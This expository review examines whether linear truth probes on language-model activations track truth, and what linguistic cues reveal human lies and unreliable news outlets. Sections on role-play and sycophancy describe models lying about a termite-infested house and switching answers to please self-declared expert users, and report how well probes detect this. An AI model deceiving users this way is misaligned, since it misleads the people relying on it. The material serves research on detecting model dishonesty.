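When Marks and Tegmark began their work, the main evidence against truth probes was their failure on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had rebuilt an earlier probe, a small neural network that read a model's late layers. They trained it on statements about subjects such as animals, companies and inventions, then tested it on scientific facts. It was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated versions of the same facts,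 such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was right only 37% to 41% of the time, worse than guessing.

They then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

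Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a pattern in the activations that explains this failure. They approximated the activation of a statement as

topic average + t·g + t·p·h

where t marks truth as before, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction h points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

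We can work out from this what a difference-of-means probe will do. If it sees only affirmative statements, p is always +1 and its direction is g + h. Among negated statements, however, truth moves activations along g − h. The gap between its scores for true and false negated statements is therefore proportional to

(g + h)·(g − h) = |g|² − |h|²

If h is longer than g, the gap is negative and the probe does worse than chance.

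The formula also suggests why adding 550 negations helped so little. If a fraction e of the training statements are negated, the probe's direction is g + (1 − 2e)h. Levinstein and Herrmann's seven original datasets held about 16,000 statements, so negations made up about 3% of the total and would have reduced the h term by only about 7%. If half of the statements are negated, the h term disappears. The explanation can only be approximate, because their probe wasn't linear.

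The direction h may well represent the association between words mentioned earlier. The product t·p is +1 both for "Bhopal is in India", which is true and affirmative, and for "Bhopal is not in India", which is false and negated, and the two names belong together in both sentences. So a probe trained on affirmative sentences from one template can still learn this confound instead of truth. Testing the probe on negated sentences can expose the confound, because there the association no longer matches truth.

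Bürger and colleagues trained probes on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements about five topics and tested them on a sixth. Their method and ordinary logistic regression were both right about 94% of the time. On sentences that joined claims with "and" or "or", their method was right 75% of the time and logistic regression 70%.

They also tested these probes on role-play. In one scenario, LLaMA3-8B played an estate agent who needed to sell a house with hidden termites, and in a matching scenario the house had no pests. In both, the agent told the buyer in nearly the same words that the house had no known bug problems. Across 26 pairs of scenarios, the model produced 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The new method classified 95% of these correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The test left out ambiguous replies, which are probably harder to classify.

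When Bürger and colleagues removed the two directions from the activations of the city statements, a new probe could still separate the true statements from the false ones. They attribute this to features that correlate with truth within a single topic, and they balance the number of statements from each topic so that no one topic dominates the probe.

### Other properties that match the labels

Levinstein and Herrmann also have a broader objection, which doesn't depend on negation. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence. These are mostly uncontroversial, and many properties other than truth fit the labels equally well. Their summary of the paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, lists properties such as being both true and written in the style of Wikipedia, being commonly believed, and being asserted in textbooks. A probe that detected any of these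 would have done well on the datasets Levinstein and Herrmann used.

Researchers can rule out, one at a time, some of the features that a representation might track instead of truth. Writing every statement from a single template rules out Wikipedia style, and including negated sentences rules out word association. Levinstein and Herrmann accept this but doubt that researchers can rule out every alternative, because the statements that would separate truth from common belief or scientific consensus are often ones that nobody can label with certainty.

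Methods that don't use labels have the same problem. Contrast-consistent search takes pairs of a statement and its negation and looks for a probe whose two outputs are far apart and add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that other properties also fit this pattern. For most such pairs, people generally believe one statement and reject the other, so a probe for common belief would also meet these conditions, as would a probe for what a reliable writer would assert. In their tests, the method sometimes identified which sentence contained the negation, and its accuracy was at most 57%.

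Still, they think models may represent truth. They reject the argument that a system built to predict words can't be sensitive to truth, and compare such a system to an investor who cares only about profit but needs accurate beliefs about companies to make any. Tracking truth could similarly help a model predict text. They think experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Do activations contain more than the answers?

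Some researchers argue that models' activations contain information about truth that their answers leave out, because probes can be more accurate than the answers. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), for example, linear models trained on activations and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. Some estimates needed no labelled examples of the statistic being estimated, because a method trained on other statistics also worked for it.

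However, a probe can beat a model's answers without using any hidden information. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.7 to true statements and 0.6 to false ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, it calls everything true and is right half the time. A classifier that saw only those probabilities could learn from labelled examples to put the cutoff at 0.65 and always be right. In many cases, probes do better than answers mainly because they are better calibrated where the model is uncertain, not because they are confidently correct more often. In other cases, probes and answers do well on different questions, and combining them beats either alone.

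Work from 2026 mostly supports this more modest reading. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for a model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models, although the rest couldn't be recovered from the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to an error detector that already used output information raised its AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060. One of the smallest gains was on a task where the detector was already close to perfect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted whether an answer was correct at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, which was within the noise. Activations were more informative about whether the model would refuse or make something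 up. That behavior depends on the model itself, whereas whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported much larger gains. They used 50 questions to find the average difference between the activations of correct and incorrect answers, then picked the answer that lay furthest in that direction. On TruthfulQA, this was right 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for picking the answer with the highest probability. But they have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, reversing the draft's main claim.

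The TruthfulQA gains are doubtful evidence of hidden knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues used the older multiple-choice format, in which the correct answer is often the odd one out, and Namjoo and colleagues found that many answers can be guessed from their wording alone, even in the newer format. Fifty examples may be enough to learn what a correct TruthfulQA answer looks like. A direction learned from science questions couldn't have picked up those cues, and it improved TruthfulQA scores by only 5 to 13 points. When Armstrong and colleagues used that direction to choose among a model's own answers to trivia questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%.

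Some errors may also produce activations similar to those for correct answers. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors that draw on what the model has learned about a subject from errors that don't. Activations for the first kind largely overlap with those for correct answers, while activations for the second kind form separate clusters, which makes these errors easier to detect. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. Popular misconceptions are likely to be among the errors that are hard to detect, since they usually appear many times in a model's training data.

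None of this contradicts the results on city statements, which concern facts that the model has almost certainly learned. Studies of errors concern questions that it often gets wrong. There is therefore good evidence that activations separate true from false statements where the model has the relevant knowledge, but much weaker evidence that they contain a correct answer that the output does not give.

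### A spectrum of truth directions

Some probes transfer well to new domains and others fail badly. To explain both results, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has many truth directions, including some that work in almost every domain, some that work in only one, and many in between. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so it may fail elsewhere even if a more general direction exists.

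They tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides");
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level");
- logical, such as valid inferences;
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor");
- ethical, where "true" means that people generally regard the behaviour as right.

Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four. This is good evidence for a shared signal, but the signal can't be truth about the real world, because claims about what a fictional character like Frodo did aren't literally true. A signal that tracks whether a statement agrees with the relevant texts would fit the results for fiction better.

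The same probes did little better than chance on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To produce these lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They collected the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. Chat training seems to cause part of the problem. Probes trained on other types of truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat version.

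In another test set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a false statement does what the user expects and a true one counts as the lie. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types. The AUROC would have been close to 0 if the probe had learned only literal truth, because the labels were reversed, and close to 1 if it had learned only whether a statement fits what the user expects, because people ordinarily expect true statements. The result is closer to 0, which suggests that truth was still readable during the pretence.

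Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains together, and it did well on every one. They take this as evidence that general truth directions exist. But a probe can do this without any shared feature. Suppose one feature separates true from false only in geography and another only in logic, and each stays constant in the other domain. The sum of the two directions works perfectly in both. Ying and colleagues raise a similar possibility, partly because steering along their general direction made a model slightly worse at favouring correct answers. Transfer to a domain the probe has never seen is therefore better evidence of a shared signal than success after joint training.

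### Measuring how similar two probes are

Researchers often compare probes by the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. This can mislead, because activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The activations in this study have 8,192 dimensions, but most of their variation lies in fewer than 100. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together:

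weighted cosine = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

For example, take two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look nearly opposed. But if the two activation entries are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 0.01, the weighted cosine is 0.998. The second entry barely changes from one statement to the next, so the probes give almost identical scores.

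Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one domain worked on the other (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. This result weakens arguments for separate kinds of truth based on a low ordinary cosine, including one in Armstrong and colleagues' draft.

However, the 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe trained on the test domain is almost always correct on that domain, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must do well too. The measure explains why probes with a low ordinary cosine can still transfer well, but it doesn't identify what the probes have in common.

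### Erasing truth directions

Ying and colleagues also looked for general and domain-specific directions by removing directions from the model's activations. Replacing each activation x with x − (x·v)v, where v is a probe's direction scaled to length 1, removes all variation along v. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction, trained another on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first probe was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on a test of lying about insider trading. After removing these general directions, and others shared by groups of domains, they trained a separate probe on each domain. Each was accurate in its own domain and close to chance in the others.

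Another method, LEACE, removes whatever a linear probe could use to predict a given label while changing the activations as little as possible. Ying and colleagues used it to erase one type of truth at a time and then trained new probes on the other types. The new probes were still perfect on the type they were trained on, but they transferred to only some of the others. Which ones they failed on depended on the type erased. We would expect this if the types share some directions but not all.

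The most specific directions are less clearly related to truth. A confound could also produce a direction that predicts the labels in one dataset and nowhere else. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious features. If it phrased false statements about fiction slightly differently from true ones, a probe could find a direction that was specific to fiction but tracked phrasing instead of truth. The transfer results are less likely to have this problem, unless several of the datasets share the same difference in phrasing.

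### What matched sentences leave open

When city sentences all follow a single template, a probe can't separate true from false ones by surface style. It could still be using a feature such as "a reliable writer would say this". A model would need information about where Bhopal is to represent either that feature or truth, so the need for such information supports both views equally. In an earlier version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark state that their datasets make no attempt to separate truth from what people widely believe, or from what educated people believe.

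The two views lead to different predictions when reliable writers are wrong. The science statements that Levinstein and Herrmann used include "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch". As they point out, this isn't clearly true, but a textbook writer could easily write it. A probe that tracked what reliable writers say would classify it as true, while a probe that tracked truth might not. Curated datasets contain few such cases because researchers choose claims that nobody disputes. When one is included and labeled "true", the probe gets credit for agreeing with the textbook.

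Training on matched sentences also doesn't guarantee that a probe will ignore style when style varies. The difference of means on such sentences is 2u, so raising s by 1 changes the score by 2u·v. That change is zero only if the model's truth and style directions are perpendicular, and sentences that all have the same style give no information about the angle between them. If the model has learned to treat sober wording as a sign that a claim is true, the angle will be less than 90 degrees, and the probe will score a falsehood higher in encyclopedic prose than in a tabloid headline.

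## Do lies leave marks in a person's language?

A model can learn to link style with falsehood only if people tend to write false things differently from true ones. Lying is one possible cause of such a difference, because a liar has to invent material, keep the story consistent and hide what they really think, and the strain might show in their words. If it does, a model trained on enough text could learn these signs, and a truth probe might detect them instead of truth. Psychologists have looked for such signs for decades and found many small differences between lies and honest statements, but the differences change with the situation, and some may be due to chance and selective reporting.

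### Weak cues and poor judges

A deception cue is a measurable feature of speech or text that differs on average between lies and honest statements. Researchers usually report its strength as an effect size d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

If the feature follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, d converts directly into an AUROC. Pick one honest statement and one lie at random. The difference between their scores has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add up. The chance that the scores fall in the expected order is therefore

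AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A cue with d = 0.10 has an AUROC of 0.53. Someone who sorts equal numbers of lies and honest statements by that cue, with the cutoff halfway between the averages, will be right Φ(d/2) of the time, or 52%.

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues to lying, in both behaviour and words. *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (Hauch, 2015) puts the median effect at about 0.10, and many of the cues had little or no link to lying. Liars were less forthcoming than honest people, told less compelling stories and seemed more tense. Their accounts also contained fewer ordinary imperfections, the opposite of what we would expect if carelessness were a sign of lying. The cues were stronger when people badly wanted to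 be believed, and when they were lying about something they had done wrong.

People are poor at spotting lies, as cues this weak would suggest. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of honest statements but 47% of lies. By the formula above, a single cue with d = 0.2 would also give 54% accuracy.

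*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) concludes that people detect lies poorly mainly because good cues are scarce, and that they rarely rely on the wrong ones. It compared the behaviours that make someone seem deceptive with the behaviours that go with lying. The two sets matched fairly well, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in separate analyses. People say that they watch for liars avoiding eye contact, but eye contact had only a weak link to their judgments. A language model would face the same scarcity of cues, although it might combine far more of them than a listener can.

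### Counting words by computer

Computers can count kinds of words that no listener would keep track of. Hauch pooled 44 studies that used computers to do this for honest and deceptive accounts, and calculated average effects for 79 cues. The table shows some of these effects as d, corrected for small samples. Positive values mean that the cue is more common in honest accounts, whereas DePaulo and colleagues used the opposite sign. The last column gives each cue's AUROC when it is read in the direction that better separates honest from deceptive accounts.

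| Feature | Effect size | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of content words | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Number of words | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Exclusive words ("but", "except", "without") | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Words about hearing | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| First-person pronouns, all kinds | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Tentative words ("may", "perhaps") | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Negations | −0.15 | 0.54 |
| Anger words | −0.27 | 0.58 |
| Writing errors | no reliable difference | – |
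| Words expressing certainty | no reliable difference | – |

The largest effects fit the theory that lying takes mental effort, which leaves less capacity for varying words or drawing fine distinctions. Liars also used fewer words but more sentences, which fits the theory less neatly, although the finding about sentences comes from only nine studies.

The results for surface style are mostly weak or unexpected. Hauch predicted that liars would sound less certain, but they used slightly fewer tentative words than honest people. Her explanation is that liars avoid expressing doubt because they think it makes them less credible. In one of the studies, liars were also more likely to edit their words as they typed, which could explain why liars didn't make more errors overall. These data offer little support for a model that treats hedging or bad spelling as a sign of lying.

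The averages also hide cues that change direction with the situation. Liars used "I" and similar words less than honest people did when describing a negative event (0.27), but more when the event was neutral (−0.25). They also used these words less when talking with another person (0.34) and more when there was no interaction (−0.22). Highly motivated liars used fewer words about what they saw, heard or felt, whereas unmotivated liars tended to use more. Motivation didn't always make cues stronger. The difference in word count was 0.47 for unmotivated liars and 0.18 for highly motivated ones.

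So liars do not consistently avoid "I". A linear probe that relied on pronouns would detect some kinds of lie and miss others, unless the model had already combined the pronouns with information about the situation.

### Could a literature like this arise without any real cues?

In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), Timothy Luke simulated research on deception cues and found that small samples, few estimates per cue and selective publication could produce much of the pattern in published results even if the cues didn't exist. He concluded that the literature could not show whether any given cue was real or a false positive.

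A calculation shows how this can happen. The median study in Hauch's collection had 103 accounts, or roughly 50 honest and 50 deceptive ones. A study of that size measures d with a standard error of about √(2/50) = 0.2. If the true effect is zero, one study in 40 will still find a statistically significant difference in the predicted direction by chance. The measured effect in these studies has to be at least 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39, and its average is 0.47.

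If researchers publish all of the significant results but only one in ten of the others, the average published effect will be 0.09, nearly the same as the median DePaulo and colleagues found. If they publish only the significant results, the average will be 0.47, about as large as the strongest effect in Hauch's table.

That second scenario takes 39 unpublished failures to get one success, but the failures can all come from a single study, because a word-counting program tests dozens of cues at once. A researcher who tests 79 useless cues should expect about four significant differences, two of them in the predicted direction, and can leave out the rest. Seven of Hauch's 44 studies reported only their significant findings.

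Selective reporting is a less plausible explanation for the difference in word count. The average difference comes from 42 studies and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.29. Individual results ranged from −1.25 to 1.43, which is more variation than we would expect from chance in studies of typical size. The studies probably differed in some real way, though the difference may have been in the task people were given and not in how lying affects language.

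### Adding weak cues together

Even very weak cues can be useful in large numbers. If twenty independent cues each have d = 0.2, adding up their scores makes the gap between lies and honest statements 20 times as large, but makes the standard deviation only √20 times as large. The total therefore has

d = 0.2 × √20 = 0.89

which gives an AUROC of 0.74 and an accuracy of 67%. No listener could keep track of twenty such differences, but a model might.

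The calculation requires the cues to be independent, and many aren't. For instance, the variety of content words and the variety of all words are nearly the same measurement. If n cues each have effect size δ and every pair has a correlation of ρ within each group, the best combination has

d² = nδ² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Combining twenty cues, each with an effect size (δ) of 0.2 and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 with every other cue, gives a d of only 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.60. Adding more cues of the same kind hardly helps, because the combined d can never exceed δ/√ρ, or 0.37.

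The cues also have to stay the same from one setting to the next. Suppose someone trains a classifier on the twenty independent cues, then uses it in a setting where five of them are reversed, as pronouns were in Hauch's data. Its d falls from 0.89 to 0.45, which gives an AUROC of 0.62. If ten are reversed, it does no better than guessing.

In practice, classifiers appear to detect lies fairly well. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of research and pooled the results of 3,653 classifiers. Average accuracy was 74.4% after adjusting for unequal numbers of lies and honest statements, compared with 55.2% in earlier work on single word-count cues. A classifier would need about 43 independent cues with an effect size of *d* = 0.2, or 172 with *d* = 0.1, to reach 74.4%.

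One reason to doubt that lying leaves many marks is that better ways of representing text have barely raised lie-detection accuracy. Replacing hand-chosen linguistic features with embeddings (lists of numbers that capture a text's meaning) added only 1.5 percentage points. Small language models with further training on the task did 3.5 points better than simple statistical classifiers, while large language models did 1.2 points worse. Researchers mostly just prompted the large models, so this isn't a fair test of what their activations contain. Still, if lies had a rich and consistent style, we would expect more capable models to detect more of it.

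How researchers collected the data made a bigger difference. Classifiers were 18.5 points more accurate on data from online experiments than from offline ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that online datasets' larger size may explain this. They also found that only about 12% of the reports used fully verifiable statements. In many of the others, researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth and had to trust that they complied.

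### What successful classifiers may be detecting

*Lying Words*, by Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues (2003), is one of the best-known studies to find differences between honest and deceptive language. Their program counted words in five sets of honest and deceptive statements and classified 61% correctly overall, and 67% when the topic stayed the same. Liars referred to themselves less, used more negative emotion words and used fewer exclusive words, such as "but" and "except".

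Hauch's later synthesis supports only part of this pattern. The differences in exclusive words and negative emotion words held up on average, but "I" and similar words taken alone showed no reliable difference. Newman and colleagues also expected words about anxiety to be especially informative, but Hauch found no difference in those.

Studies of fake hotel reviews have reported much stronger results. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) reported a classifier that was nearly 90% accurate. But the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, while the researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write the fake ones. The two sets of reviews therefore differed in who wrote them and why, as well as in whether the writers were lying. A classifier could score just as well by recognising how paid workers write as by recognising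 lies.

This is the same problem as in the toy case, where truth and style always matched in training. Loconte and colleagues warn that the problem may have inflated reported accuracy, and 74 of their 289 reports used these hotel reviews or a later set by the same group. A large part of the evidence that lies have a style therefore comes from data in which lying can't be separated from the source of the text.

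Testing a classifier on a different dataset can expose such confounds, but researchers had done this for only 24% of the models that Loconte and colleagues reviewed. Accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average in these tests than in tests within one dataset. The drop is modest, but a "different" dataset may still be quite similar, such as another collection of fake reviews. Larger differences can reduce accuracy to chance, as happened in some earlier studies when researchers trained a classifier on deceptive opinions and tested it on false accounts of people's plans. Other work found that some cues carried over between topics within one language but not between languages.

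These tests should now be easier to run. Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026) put 41 datasets with 387,995 statements into a common format in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*. Their collection also shows how narrow the evidence is. English accounts for 95.5% of the statements, and in nearly three quarters of the datasets the lies are mainly outright fabrications. The researchers asked 82 authors for data that weren't publicly available, and only three provided any.

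### Arguing for something you don't believe

Most datasets don't separate lying from being wrong. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) built three that do, called DeFaBel. They asked participants to write persuasive arguments about TruthfulQA questions on which people disagree, such as whether eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted what its writer believed, whether or not the claim was true.

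The first collection has 1,031 German texts. Its participants reported their belief only after writing, and the exercise might have changed their minds. The other two collections have 968 German and 804 English texts. Their participants first chose a statement they strongly believed and explained why, then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite claim. Comparing each person's honest and deceptive writing removes the confound in the hotel reviews, because every writer contributes equally to both groups.

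Velutharambath and colleagues measured the standard cues, including word counts, pronouns, emotion words, vocabulary and readability. None correlated significantly with deception in any of the three collections. They then ran the same analysis on four other English datasets and found some significant correlations, but these were weak and inconsistent. A score meant to capture how authentic a text sounds was higher for honest opinions, but it was higher for lies in sentences on freely chosen topics and in accounts of people's plans. Lies tended to have a more varied vocabulary in three of the four datasets, the opposite of what Hauch's averages suggest.

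Failing to find a significant correlation doesn't show that there is no effect. Velutharambath and colleagues corrected for the number of features they tested, which made significance harder to reach. If they tested about 100 features on the 804 English texts, a cue would need a measured effect of about d = 0.25 to count as significant, and a cue with a true effect of 0.2 would usually have been missed.

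Their classifiers are better evidence, because these could combine cues that were too weak to detect separately. Suppose that twenty of the 100 features were real, independent cues of 0.2 and the rest were useless. A classifier that weights each feature by the difference it observes in n training texts has, on new texts, an expected d of roughly

D² / √(D² + 4p/n)

where D is the value with perfect weights and p is the number of features. The term 4p/n is the cost of estimating the weights from limited data. With D² = 0.8, p = 100 and n = 600, the result is 0.66, so the classifier should be right about 63% of the time. In fact, classifiers trained on these features did about as well as random guessing on the two later collections, and worse than that on the first. A language model with further training on the texts did no better. The same methods had F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8 on one of the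 opinion datasets, so they can find regularities when these are present.

These arguments therefore seem unlikely to contain many independent cues of the size Hauch found. That may not hold for other kinds of lie. The participants wrote short persuasive texts and had little to lose, although the researchers offered a bonus for convincing arguments and told those in the two later studies that their texts would appear in a public forum. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that persuasive writers use the same techniques whether or not they believe the claim. Someone lying to the police about where they were last night has a harder task and more at stake.

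They also asked four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each writer was being deceptive. They instructed the models to give intention more weight than factual accuracy, because a writer could hold false beliefs. The models called most texts honest. When Mistral-7B wrongly called an honest text deceptive, it most often gave misrepresented facts as the reason, and it often called deceptive arguments honest because their claims were accurate. At least in these fairly small models, judgments of honesty seem to depend heavily on whether the content is true.

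### Lies made of true statements

The best-supported verbal cue is how much detail an account contains. Honest people typically give more (d = 0.55, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.65), according to earlier work cited in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021). But detail is part of an account's content, not its surface style. Someone could rewrite a witness's statement in formal prose, or add slang and exclamation marks, without removing any detail. The cue also has little application to most truth-probe datasets, because people can write statements like "Bhopal is in Peru" without having to remember an experience.

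Some cues appear even when a liar says nothing false. In *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, Vrij, Leal and Deeb studied people who lied by leaving things out. Everything these participants said was true, but they gave more common-knowledge details (general information anyone could supply) than honest participants did. The difference appeared in both the important and the unimportant parts of their accounts, however much they left out.

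A model that could recognise every liar would therefore flag true statements from someone hiding part of a story, but not a DeFaBel participant's sincere argument that watermelon seeds cause indigestion. It would miss most of TruthfulQA's falsehoods for the same reason.

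## Do unreliable sources write differently?

A website full of false health stories might show no signs of lying if its writers believe the stories. The site could still have a recognisable style, and a model could learn that text in this style tends to be false.

A source is easier to recognise than a single lie because its writing habits recur throughout its text. Suppose a website uses slightly more emotional words than other sites, with an effect size of d = 0.2 for a single paragraph. If paragraphs vary independently, d grows with the square root of their number, as it does for independent cues to lying. The AUROC for recognising the website is then 0.56 with one paragraph, 0.76 with 25 and 0.92 with 100.

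A reader can learn to recognise a website's writing without being able to tell whether the site is unreliable, because unreliable sites also differ from one another. If reliable and unreliable sites differ by δ on average, and sites of the same kind vary around their average with a standard deviation of τ, then d can't exceed δ/τ, however much of a site someone reads. A model can get around this limit for sites in its training data by learning the style and reliability of each one, and the experiments with marked sources suggest that it might do so, but this won't help with a new site. So it matters whether researchers labelled outlets or individual claims, and whether they tested their classifiers on outlets missing from the training data.

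### Partisan outlets and false articles

*A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,627 articles from nine political publishers, all published over seven weekdays in September 2016. Three publishers were mainstream, three were hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) on the left, and three were hyperpartisan on the right. Journalists at BuzzFeed had checked each article claim by claim and given it an overall rating. The study counted an article as fake if the journalists rated it mostly false or a mixture of true and false.

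Style separated the hyperpartisan outlets from the mainstream ones fairly well. A classifier that used features such as common function words, parts of speech and readability scores was right 75% of the time on publishers not in its training data. Left-wing and right-wing outlets also wrote in similar styles. A classifier trained without any left-wing articles still recognised 74% of them as hyperpartisan.

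However, style did not help the classifier identify fake articles within the hyperpartisan outlets. It was right 55% of the time, while calling every article real would have been right 61% of the time.

Style could still predict falsehood across the whole collection, because 39% of the hyperpartisan outlets' factual articles were fake, compared with 1% of the mainstream ones. The classifier labelled 89% of hyperpartisan articles and 38% of mainstream articles as hyperpartisan. If those rates were the same for real and fake articles, about 27% of the articles it flagged would be fake, compared with 6% of the rest. A probe that detected partisan style would therefore seem to detect falsehood when tested on a mixture of these outlets, but would fail when tested on any single outlet. It would also wrongly flag articles as false from The Other 98%, a hyperpartisan site where 28 of 29 factual articles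 were mostly true.

Satire is easier to detect from its style. In a separate set of 360 articles, half of them satirical, a style classifier distinguished satire from real news 82% of the time. A model trained on such text could learn to associate a comic style with literal falsehood, even though satirists aren't trying to deceive readers.

### Classifiers that recognise the website

*Capturing the Style of Fake News* (Przybyła, 2020) is a much larger study that labelled whole outlets. It used 103,219 documents from 223 websites. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had listed 205 of the websites as fake-news or impostor sites, and the other 18 were outlets that more people trusted than distrusted in a survey. The table shows how often four classifiers assigned a document to the right group. BERT is an early language model from Google, which Przybyła trained further on this task.

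| Classifier | Random test documents | New topics | New outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylistic features | 92.7% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| Neural network that averages sentence scores | 89.9% | 89.2% | 82.5% |
| Counts of words and phrases | 99.1% | 98.9% | 70.8% |
| BERT | 99.8% | 99.7% | 79.6% |

BERT was almost perfect on outlets it had seen in training, even when the topic was new. Its error rate on new outlets was 20.4%, about 85 times as high. It had mostly learned to recognise particular websites, and a larger model trained on the same sites could also learn to recognise them.

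The 81% for stylistic features is better evidence of a shared style, since guessing would give about 51%. The features that counted against a document included emotional words such as "idiots" and "outrage". But Przybyła notes that some documents contained leftover website text, such as invitations to share a story, which the classifier may have used. There were also only 18 trusted outlets, so each test on new outlets included just a few of them, and an outlet the public trusts may not be accurate.

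The classifier's mistakes included giving The Times Mexico one of the most favourable average scores among the fake-news sites. This impostor site mixed invented stories with articles copied from reputable publications. Among the trusted outlets, the classifier scored Fox News and TheBlaze as the most similar to fake-news sites.

Przybyła presents these results as evidence against the claim that style can't be used to detect fake news. But both studies found that style distinguishes kinds of outlet, with similar accuracy. Only Potthast and colleagues tested whether style also distinguishes real from fake articles within one kind of outlet, and they found that it didn't.

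### Cues that change with the subject

Most of this research is about politics. *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics* (Francis, 2024) compared 41,172 articles on five other subjects, again labelling each article by its outlet. For each subject, the table gives the feature that differed most between credible and non-credible articles, and the AUROC that feature would have if it were normally distributed.

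| Subject | Largest difference | d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Credible outlets use more verbs of speech, such as "say" | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Entertainment | Credible articles contain denser information | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Health | Credible articles depend less on context | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Science and technology | Credible articles use the pronoun "it" more | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Sport | Non-credible articles use more clauses starting with "that" | 0.57 | 0.66 |

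All of these are larger than the strongest average cue to individual lies. But on broader measures of style, credible and non-credible outlets differed only slightly in science and hardly at all in sport.

Some cues also changed direction from topic to topic. Adjectives were more common in non-credible outlets' economic news (d = 0.71) but less common in their sports news (d = 0.43). Non-credible articles depended less on context than credible ones on the economy and science, but more on health and entertainment. Non-credible articles also tended to be more abstract and technical, contrary to the tabloid stereotype.

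These numbers describe only 13 outlets, six credible and seven not, and adding more articles from the same outlets wouldn't make that sample more representative. Reuters was one of the credible sources, for example, so the difference in verbs of speech might partly reflect how a news agency attributes its information. Francis didn't train a classifier, so we don't know whether the differences would hold for other outlets.

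### Fraudulent scientific papers

Researchers can use fraudulent papers to compare true and false reports in the same genre, with each paper labeled as fraudulent or genuine. Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist, published dozens of papers based on fabricated data before investigators reviewed all of his work. *Linguistic Traces of a Scientific Fraud* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2014) compared 24 of his fraudulent papers with 25 of his genuine ones. He was the first author of all of them, so differences between writers can't explain much of the result.

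The fraudulent papers used more words expressing certainty or precision (0.49% of words, compared with 0.34%) and fewer words that soften a finding, such as "somewhat". A classifier trained on all but one of the papers correctly classified the remaining one 71.4% of the time. With only 49 papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 59% to 84%.

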